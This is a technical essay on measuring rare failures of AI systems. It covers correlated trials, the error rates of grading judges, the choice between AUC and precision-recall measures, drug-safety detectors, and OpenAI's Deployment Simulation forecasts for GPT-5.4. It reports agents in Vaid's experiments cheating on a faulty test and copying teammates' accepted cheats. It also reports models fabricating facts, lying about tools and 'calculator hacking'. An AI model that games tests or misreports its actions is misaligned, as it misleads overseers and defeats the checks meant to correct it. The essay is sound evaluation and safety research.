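The table applies the correction to a clean test of 20,000 trials. The last column uses a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary across clusters and calculates the chance of a clean test directly.

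| Test | ρ | Effective trials | Bound from 3 / effective trials | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 unrelated prompts | 0 | 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 2,000 templates × 10 variations | 0.1 | 10,526 | 0.029% | 0.021% |
| 800 templates × 25 variations | 0.1 | 5,882 | 0.051% | 0.030% |
| 200 prompts × 100 answers | 0.5 | 396 | 0.76% | 0.29% |
| 200 prompts × 100 answers | 1 | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

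The design effect is a shortcut, and in these examples it is pessimistic. Kaur recommends reporting a beta-binomial or similar bound alongside the exact one. The main difficulty is that both the design effect and the beta-binomial bound need a value for ρ, and a test without failures contains no information about it. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from earlier tests or from milder, more common failures, and should try several values.

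Running a prompt many times is the right way to measure its elicitation probability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times per prompt and found that a single answer matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. But 20,000 different prompts, answered once each, give a better estimate of the average failure rate than 200 prompts with 100 answers each.

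Evaluators do not always report whether they counted prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. The evaluators flagged 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But they had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so a reader can't work out the failure rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

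**Adaptive attacks.** If a red-teamer sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial because the messages are not independent. A second trial would require starting again with a different attacker or a fresh random seed.

Failures can also have a common cause outside the prompts, such as a faulty software update, a news event or a newly published attack. Suppose an evaluator collects 20,000 conversations over ten days and finds no failures. For causes that affect a whole day's traffic at once, the test contains only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% of days. To lower it, the evaluator would need to sample more days rather than collect more conversations from the same ten.

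### Agents that influence each other

When AI agents work together, one agent's failure can cause others to fail. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that detects the faulty test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

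When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and others reacted differently. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The wording of the task also mattered. When lone agents read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat.

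Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid also placed a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread, and on a second problem none of the agents in the networks cheated.

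Such copying makes results within a team highly correlated. If the within-team correlation ρ were 0.3 in teams of 256, the design effect would be 77.5, and 20,000 agent runs would be equivalent to about 258 independent runs. An evaluator should therefore treat each team as a single trial and run many separate teams.

Correcting the sample size is not enough if the evaluator tests agents only in isolation, because the failure rate changes in a team. Suppose an agent working alone fails once in a million tasks. In a team of 100, the chance that at least one agent starts a failure is about 1 in 10,000. If the other 99 all see it and 94% copy it, the team has about 94 failures. The average rate per agent then rises from 1 to about 94 in a million, an increase that three million failure-free trials of single agents would not reveal.

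The calculation assumes that a severe failure would spread as easily as cheating on a test, which nobody has shown. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show how readily some models copy a violation once it appears, but not how often one would first appear in real use.

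## Checking the detector that counts the failures

The sample sizes in the previous section assume a perfect grader. Real graders miss some failures and wrongly flag some acceptable outputs. When failures are rare, the false flags distort the count far more than the misses do. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 outputs, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a test of a million outputs, the expected results are as follows.

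| | Failures | Acceptable outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

An evaluator who counted flags as failures would report a rate of about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate. The count would also be nearly useless for measuring progress. If the developer fixed all ten failures, the expected number of flags would fall from 1,009 to 1,000, but the actual number varies by about 30 from one test to the next by chance.

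### Correcting the count

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' outputs, which researchers call judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Flags come either from failures that the grader catches or from acceptable outputs that it gets wrong, so

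apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the apparent rate is 0.100899%, and the estimate is (0.00100899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The estimate is correct because the formula uses the grader's exact error rates. The next table shows what happens if the evaluator gets one of them slightly wrong.

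| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.90% | 10 |
| 80% | 99.90% | 11 |
| 99% | 99.90% | 9 |
| 90% | 99.91% | 121 |
| 90% | 99.89% | −101 |

An error of ten percentage points in the detector's sensitivity barely changes the estimated failure rate, but an error of 0.01 percentage points in its specificity shifts the estimate by about eleven times the true rate. A downward shift of that size makes the estimate negative.

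Measuring specificity precisely enough is impractical, because the evaluator would need about 190 million outputs already known to be acceptable to keep the error from this measurement within half the true failure rate. Even if the evaluator knew the specificity exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would give a margin of error of about 69 failures per million, when the true rate is 10 per million.

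The correction works much better for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew both these counts and the papers at random 10,000 times, so that the final interval included the uncertainty about the judge. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from 0.7% to 9.0%. That uncertainty is acceptable if the outcome occurs in a third of cases, but not if it occurs once in 100,000.

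*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines another way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The method starts with the failure rate in a sample that people have labelled, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full test and on that sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator. Both methods are still unreliable when failures are very rare. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 2,000 outputs has a 98% chance of containing no failures, so the human labels will probably all be zeros and the adjustment will be mostly noise.

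Low sensitivity is a serious problem when the grader flags few or no failures. If a grader of known sensitivity flags nothing in n trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 / (n × sensitivity), so a grader that catches one failure in five raises the bound from 3/n to 15/n. This bound holds only if the sensitivity figure applies to the kind of failure being counted. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of AI agents that handle customer transactions caught about a fifth of the known error patterns. It concludes that, without independent human data, zero flags from such a judge put no limit on the true rate, because the judge may miss whole kinds of error. The one-fifth figure is also a share of error patterns, while the flag rate is a share of conversation turns, and the Rogan-Gladen formula requires both in the same unit.

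### How accurate safety graders are

A specificity of 99.9% is generous by the standard of published checks. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automatic safety judge with two human experts on 270 answers. The judge agreed with the human labels on 234 answers, wrongly flagged 10 as unsafe and missed 26 unsafe ones. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 answers, so they can't be used in the Rogan-Gladen formula. The paper's positive predictive value (PPV) of 94.4% implies about 169 correct flags, so the humans labelled about 195 answers unsafe and 75 safe. On the usual definitions, the judge's sensitivity was about 87% and its false positive rate about 13%.

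The judge's PPV was high because 72% of the answers were unsafe. If one answer in 1,000 were unsafe, its PPV would be about 0.6%. The paper treats its rates of unsafe answers as conservative because the judge missed more unsafe answers than it wrongly flagged safe ones. That holds for this sample, but with the same error rates the judge would overcount unsafe answers if fewer than about half were unsafe. A check like this also couldn't confirm a very high specificity, because a judge with no false flags on 75 safe answers could still have a false positive rate of 4%.

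Definitions vary elsewhere too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests models that look for errors in scientific papers. It defines the false positive rate as the share of flags that are false, or one minus PPV. When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut its false flags from 12 to 9. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the "false positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%.

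A grader's error rates also change with the material it reads:

- **Style.** Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes such as the style of an answer could raise the share of harmful answers that safety judges missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset.
- **Source.** *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers from models, attacks and harm categories unlike those used to validate them. Performance often fell close to chance, and moving the threshold did not fix it.
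- **Subject.** *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It measured how consistent judges were with themselves and each other, without a set of correct answers, and judges can agree and all be wrong.

When failures are rare, a small rise in the false positive rate distorts the failure count more than the large drop in sensitivity that Eiras and colleagues measured. In the opening example, losing 24 points of sensitivity would reduce the true flags from 9 to between 6 and 7, while raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 1,000 false flags. A new model can therefore appear twice as dangerous as the old one, with no more failures, if its writing style makes the grader slightly more likely to flag acceptable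 responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that an evaluator who reuses one calibration for several models assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

### What each metric hides

The two-normal-curves model from the first section shows how much a detector's results depend on its threshold. An AUC of 0.99 puts the average score of failures 3.29 standard deviations above the average for acceptable outputs. The table shows the results of applying this detector to a million outputs with a base rate of 0.01%, or 100 failures.

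| False positive rate | Sensitivity | LR+ | Flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 19 | 50,090 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 579 | 1,058 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 3,340 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.001% | 16% | 16,500 | 26 | 62% |

All four rows have the same AUC. The first detector setting finds nearly every failure but raises 500 false flags for each one it finds. The last setting's flags are mostly correct, but it misses five failures in six. No single number can describe both how many failures a setting misses and how many of its flags are false.

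| Measure | What it hides when failures are rare |
|---|---|
| AUC | The number of false flags at the threshold in use |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | The threshold in use, and how far the result depends on the test's base rate |
| PPV at a fixed review workload | The failures that the detector missed |
| Sensitivity at a fixed review workload | Kinds of failure absent from the test set |
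| LR+ | The share of failures missed, and the uncertainty from having few false flags |
| Calibration in the top scores | Failures that received low scores |

To fix the workload, the evaluator first decides how many outputs people can read, then sets the threshold to produce that many flags. If reviewers could read 1,000 flags per million outputs, this detector would flag about 57 of the 100 failures. Its 57% sensitivity and 5.7% PPV at that threshold are more useful for planning than its AUC of 0.99.

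LR+ is the right measure for applying a result at a different base rate, but it is hard to estimate for a detector with very high specificity. A grader that raises no false flags on 1,000 acceptable outputs has an observed LR+ of infinity, but its true false positive rate could still be 0.3%. With a sensitivity of 90%, its LR+ would then be 300, and its PPV at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would be 0.3%.

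Rounding can hide the same problem in specificity. Spittal and colleagues list a US study of 3.75 million records, published in 2023, in which a model for predicting suicide had a specificity of 100.0% to one decimal place and an LR+ of 853.5. Its PPV was 13.9%, so about six flags in seven were false.

Calibration matters most in the top scores because those lead to action. Suppose a grader is calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are failures, and it gives an output a 90% probability of being a failure. The test set starts at even odds and the score implies odds of 9 to 1, so the score multiplies the odds by nine. In traffic with a base rate of 0.01%, the same score means a probability of about 0.09%. If the evaluator checks the top 1,000 outputs from real traffic and expects 50 failures among them, the count will have a margin of error of about 28%. That is precise enough to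 detect a thousandfold error in the scores but not a small one.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity as the threshold changes. The area under it (AUPRC) is the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. For the detector above, the AUPRC is about 0.25 at a base rate of 0.01% and about 0.99 on a test set that is half failures, while the AUC is 0.99 on both.

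The lower number seems more realistic, and many researchers have concluded that AUPRC is the better measure when events are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that, for imbalanced data, the precision-recall plot is more informative than the ROC plot, from which the AUC is calculated. *As easy as APC* (2021), a paper on a method for incomplete time-series data, is typical of later work. It warns that the ROC curve can look extremely optimistic and uses AUPRC as its main measure.

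McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

FPR is the false positive rate, and both averages are over thresholds set at the scores of the true events. The AUC weights all false positives equally. The AUPRC divides the FPR at each threshold by the share of cases flagged, so it gives much more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where the detector flags very few cases.

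Suppose a test set contains 100 failures. If the highest-ranked failure moves from second place to first, PPV at that point rises from 50% to 100%. If the fiftieth-ranked failure moves from place 10,000 to place 9,999, PPV there rises by 0.00005 percentage points. Each move corrects one wrongly ordered pair and raises the AUC by the same amount, but the first move raises the AUPRC about a million times as much as the second.

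The better weighting therefore depends on how the detector will be used. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the ranking matters, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive trials. They recommend AUC when the use is unknown or when missed events are the greater danger. They consider a misleadingly high AUC a communication problem that doesn't affect which of two models is better.

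They also found that AUPRC can favour groups with more events. In simulations of two groups, one with a base rate of 5% and the other 1%, choosing models by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking in the 5% group, and under one procedure it made the ranking in the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. An evaluator who chose a grader by AUPRC might likewise get one that works well on topics where failures are common and poorly elsewhere.

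McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. This shows careless citation, but only the mathematical argument counts against the claim itself.

Their advice to use AUC when misses do serious harm is hard to apply to very rare failures. It depends on the user choosing a low threshold, as in early cancer screening. In the example above, catching 95% of failures means reading 50,090 flags per million outputs. If reviewers can read only about 1,000, they need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and the part of the ROC curve below that rate contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC. AUPRC gives more weight to this region, but *Resolving power* (2023) notes that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when events are few.

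More recent guidance puts less weight on either area. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by an international medical council on using AI to monitor the side effects of medicines, recommends measuring PPV and sensitivity at the thresholds users will apply. For a safety grader, this means reporting both at the planned review workload. An evaluator can still use the areas to compare early versions of a detector before anyone has chosen a threshold.

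### Reviewing the flags

Human review removes most of the false flags without an estimate of specificity. In the opening example, people would read the 1,009 flagged outputs and confirm about nine failures. If there are too many flags to read, they can estimate the number of failures among them by reading a random sample and multiplying the share confirmed by the total number of flags.

Reviewing a random sample of flags works poorly when the PPV is very low. At the 5% false positive rate in the table of thresholds, a random 1,000 of the 50,090 flags would contain about two failures, too few for a useful estimate. With a stricter threshold, 1,000 flags would contain about 57 failures, but the detector would miss more failures overall.

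Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false flags, they would add ten failures to the nine real ones and more than double the count. A second person should therefore check every confirmed failure, which means reading about 19 outputs. The two experts who checked the judge's 270 answers had a kappa of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even experts disagree, so they often need a third person or a clearer definition to settle cases.

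Apparent false positives are worth reading carefully because the reference labels may be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers into which the researchers had tried to introduce a specific false claim. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated that claim, while the judge checked for any error. People reviewed 25 answers that the judge had flagged but that were labeled as free of the claim, and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

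### Finding the missed failures

Reviewing flags gives PPV but cannot reveal what the detector missed. For that, people also have to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. The estimate for the whole test is then

total failures = failures among flags + (unflagged outputs / unflagged outputs read) × failures found in that sample

Missed failures are hard to count because almost all outputs are unflagged and almost none of those are failures. Suppose reviewers have confirmed nine failures among the flagged outputs for every million outputs overall, and then read a sample of unflagged outputs and find no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of missed failures. The last column treats the confirmed rate of nine per million as exact.

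| Unflagged outputs read | Upper bound on missed failures per million | Lowest sensitivity still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 23% |
| 333,000 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 million | 1 | 90% |

To confirm that the grader catches 90% of failures, reviewers would have to read 3 million unflagged outputs, more than the original test contained, and find no failures. At one minute each, that would take 50,000 hours. A smaller sample can still reveal a grader that misses many failures. In the audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, for example, reading 1,000 of the 19,200 unflagged conversations and finding no failures would have put an upper limit of about 58 on the number of missed cases. The human check in *Eval-Pair Matrix* could only put the upper limit on missed errors at about 10% of unflagged answers.

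Reviewers can find more failures by reading more of the outputs most likely to contain them, such as those with scores just below the threshold. Weighting the results then corrects the estimated failure rate for this uneven sampling. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used this method on 46,479 machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of language models checked 3,000 of them, including the 500 with the highest risk scores, and found major errors in 207, or 6.9%. After weighting, the estimated rate of major errors in the full collection was 2.9%.

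The weights also changed where the errors appeared to be. The 500 riskiest translations contained 140 of the 207 errors in the sample. But the full collection had an estimated 1,363 errors, so about 90% were outside the riskiest group. Similarly, most suicides in Pokorny's study were outside his high-risk group.

Even with weighting, the estimate is imprecise when reviewers find almost no failures in the largest group. Suppose they read 1,000 of 900,000 low-scoring outputs and find one failure. The weighted estimate is 900 failures, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 23 to 5,000. Omitting the low-scoring group would be worse, because a failure that the grader can't detect at all may get a very low score.

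It takes less work to collect known failures and count how many the grader catches. Seventy are enough to measure a sensitivity of 87% to within about ten percentage points, but the result applies only to failures like those collected. CIOMS warns that when researchers search for events with keywords or an existing model, the hardest ones are less likely to enter the test set, which makes sensitivity look too high. Known failures should therefore come from sources that don't depend on the grader, such as user complaints, incident reports and red-team tests, and should include difficult examples.

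Human reviewers are also more likely to miss rare failures than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Someone who has read 5,000 harmless conversations may not notice a failure in the next one. An evaluator can measure this by mixing known failures into the reading queue without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, the upper bounds in the table should be a quarter higher.

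### Three cases from drug safety

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects, has long required researchers to find rare items in very large collections. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) draws on three detectors from this field. It identifies two common faults in test sets, an unrealistic share of events and a lack of difficult ones, and recommends examining individual cases as well as statistics.

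| Task | Test material | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find reports involving pregnancy | About 8,000 reports labelled by hand | 75% | 92% |
| Find duplicate reports about medicines | 100 flags for PPV, and sets of known duplicates for sensitivity | 40% to 86% | 54% |
| Find people's names in reports | Every word in 5,042 randomly chosen reports | 87% | 55% |

The pregnancy detector is a set of rules. According to *Pregnancy algorithm*, a page from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, its sensitivity rises from 75% to 91% for reports sent in one standard electronic format, while its PPV stays at 92%. A user who looked only at flagged reports would not see that the detector misses many more cases in some formats than in others.

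Duplicates are by far the rarest of the three. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of a million reports have one duplicate, a random pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a match. In *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) therefore measured PPV and sensitivity separately. To measure PPV, they fed random pairs of reports to the detector until it flagged 100. This took 20.5 billion pairs, and a doctor judged 54 of the flagged pairs to be true duplicates. Nearly half the flags were wrong, even though the detector wrongly flagged only about two pairs in a billion.

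That test could not show how many duplicates the detector had missed. Barrett and colleagues measured sensitivity on collections of known duplicates, mostly from national drug regulators, and it ranged from 40% to 86% depending on the collection. Even a person with the same data could not have recognised some of these duplicates, because the regulators had more information than the shared database contained.

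Two detectors can also be compared without knowing how many duplicates exist. On the same stream of random pairs, the new detector found 2.63 true duplicates per billion pairs and the older one found 1.85. Since the unknown total was the same for both, the new detector appears to be about 1.4 times as sensitive, although this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 54 and 41 true duplicates. Evaluators could compare two safety graders this way by running both on the same traffic and reviewing all the flags.

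The older detector's worldwide PPV of 41% masked some very poor results. In one African country, it flagged 42,933 pairs, and none of the 15 that the doctor checked were duplicates. It used global reporting patterns to judge how unusual a match was, and those patterns did not fit that country. The new detector, which uses national patterns, flagged 409 pairs there, and 6 of the 15 checked were duplicates.

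Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) could measure sensitivity directly in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* because names are less rare. Annotators labelled every word in a random sample of 5,042 reports, 71 of which contained names. If only 1 in 100,000 reports contained a name, a random sample would need about 7 million reports to include 71 with names. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the words that weren't names, but there were so many of these words that 45% of its flags were false.

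An expert then read all 13 reports in which the detector had missed part of a name. One missed name could identify a person directly, two could when combined with other details, and ten were unlikely to identify anyone. The expert also checked the false flags and found that the detector had removed clinically relevant information from about 1 report in 160. When Meldau and colleagues added hand-written rules to the detector, sensitivity rose only from 87% to 88%, and PPV fell from 55% to 26%. The rules were a poor addition by those figures, but one of the few extra names they caught was a surname that the detector alone had left in the text.

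## Replaying real conversations before release

A failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the grader, and the prompts that evaluators write rarely match what users send. A developer can avoid this problem by reusing real conversations. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an older model. The developer uses the share of these replies that count as failures to forecast the failure rate after release, and can later check the forecast against real use.

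### How the method works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
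4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and calculate the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Keeping the graders the same prevents anyone from changing the definition of a failure between the forecast and the outcome. But false flags raise both the predicted and observed failure rates, so a forecast can look accurate when both are too high. In real conversations with GPT-5.4, the self-harm grader flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000, and a false positive rate of 0.0037% would produce that many flags even if none of the replies were failures.

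The older model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, and the new model writes only one, so the method may miss failures that develop over several of the new model's own replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more than one turn in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

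They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The table compares some of the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with its actual rates and with those of GPT-5.2, the model whose conversations were replayed.

| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
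|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, which became three times as common, almost exactly as predicted. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. That forecast was 21 times too low. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, as the sample sizes suggest, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from only about three flagged replies. For disallowed content, the forecast was too low in eight of the 11 categories,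 which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than being too high.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The median error for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts is also about 1.5-fold.

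However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold. The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories, compared with seven when using GPT-5.2's rates, but its largest error was 21-fold, compared with about fivefold for GPT-5.2's rates.

### Testing the forecasts against simpler methods

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts, filing the predictions and the planned statistical tests before seeing the outcomes. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, the main ones, on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

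They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that the previous model's rates will continue. The other uses what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts selected because earlier models handled them badly. To turn a model's failure rate on these prompts (x) into a forecast of its rate in real use (q), they fitted the following line to data from three earlier models, separately for each category:

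log q = α log x + β

This method is fragile because each line has only three points. It forecast 0.7 cases of assistance with non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies, while the simulation forecast 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4.

For the formal tests, each forecast received a penalty based on how improbable it made the observed number of flags. If p is the forecast rate and K of N real replies had a flag, then

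penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The table gives one-sided p-values for the average penalty across categories. A small p-value means the simulation's advantage would be unlikely if the simulation were really no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | Against previous rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
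| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues corrected two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. Because the corrections came late, they do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation that the simulation is better than Challenging Prompts.

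Overall, the simulation predicted no better than the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. When a rate barely changes, the old rate is already a good estimate, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

This test also reveals little about the rarest failures, because the average penalty depends mostly on common behaviours. Lying about tools affected the total about 70 times as much as extremism did. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had the lower average penalty, though not necessarily by a statistically significant margin.

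### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Both the simulation and Challenging Prompts covered nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, making 27 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
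| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Large changes for GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Press accounts such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* take the 92% and 54% from the first row. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change. The simulation still did better than Challenging Prompts without that category, but by less. Only the last row comes from forecasts that the team made without knowing the outcomes. A developer also can't tell before release which changes will be large, so 20 out of 27 is closer to the success rate to expect in practice.

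### Simulation error and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce the real service, or because users send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the messages then match those in real use, so any remaining gap between the forecast and the real rate comes from the simulation.

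Suppose GPT-5.4 has 4 flags per 100,000 replies when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, 5 when it replays its own, and 20 in real use. The change in users' messages accounts for a factor of 5/4 = 1.25, and the simulation accounts for a factor of 20/5 = 4. Multiplying them gives the full fivefold error. In other cases, one error can raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so they partly cancel.

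In the actual forecasts, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. The next set of forecasts will test the fix better than this estimate does, because the estimate uses the same data that revealed the problem.

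Users' messages also change while a model is deployed. In the median category, the flag rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during those months may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

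Replaying recent conversations doesn't help test a new ability, because a developer cannot replay tasks that no earlier model could attempt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI discovered the failures during limited internal use and paused access.

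### The rarest failures the method can find

OpenAI's summary says that replaying real conversations cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Its researchers preregistered a higher threshold for finding new kinds of misbehaviour, about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000.

The limit of 1 in 200,000 matches the number of conversations sampled from each earlier model. A failure that rare would occur once on average in such a sample, and could easily not occur at all.

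The threshold of 1 in 35,000 applies to the audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release. The sample is larger, but the standard is much stricter. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would always notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that exceeded the threshold, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the lowest rate θ for which

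P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 conversations) ≤ 0.05 / 10

The solution is θ = 0.00286%, which gives 20 expected occurrences. The table shows how the limit depends on both the standard and the sample size.

| Standard | Occurrences expected | Limit with 200,000 conversations | Limit with 700,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occurrence on average | 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
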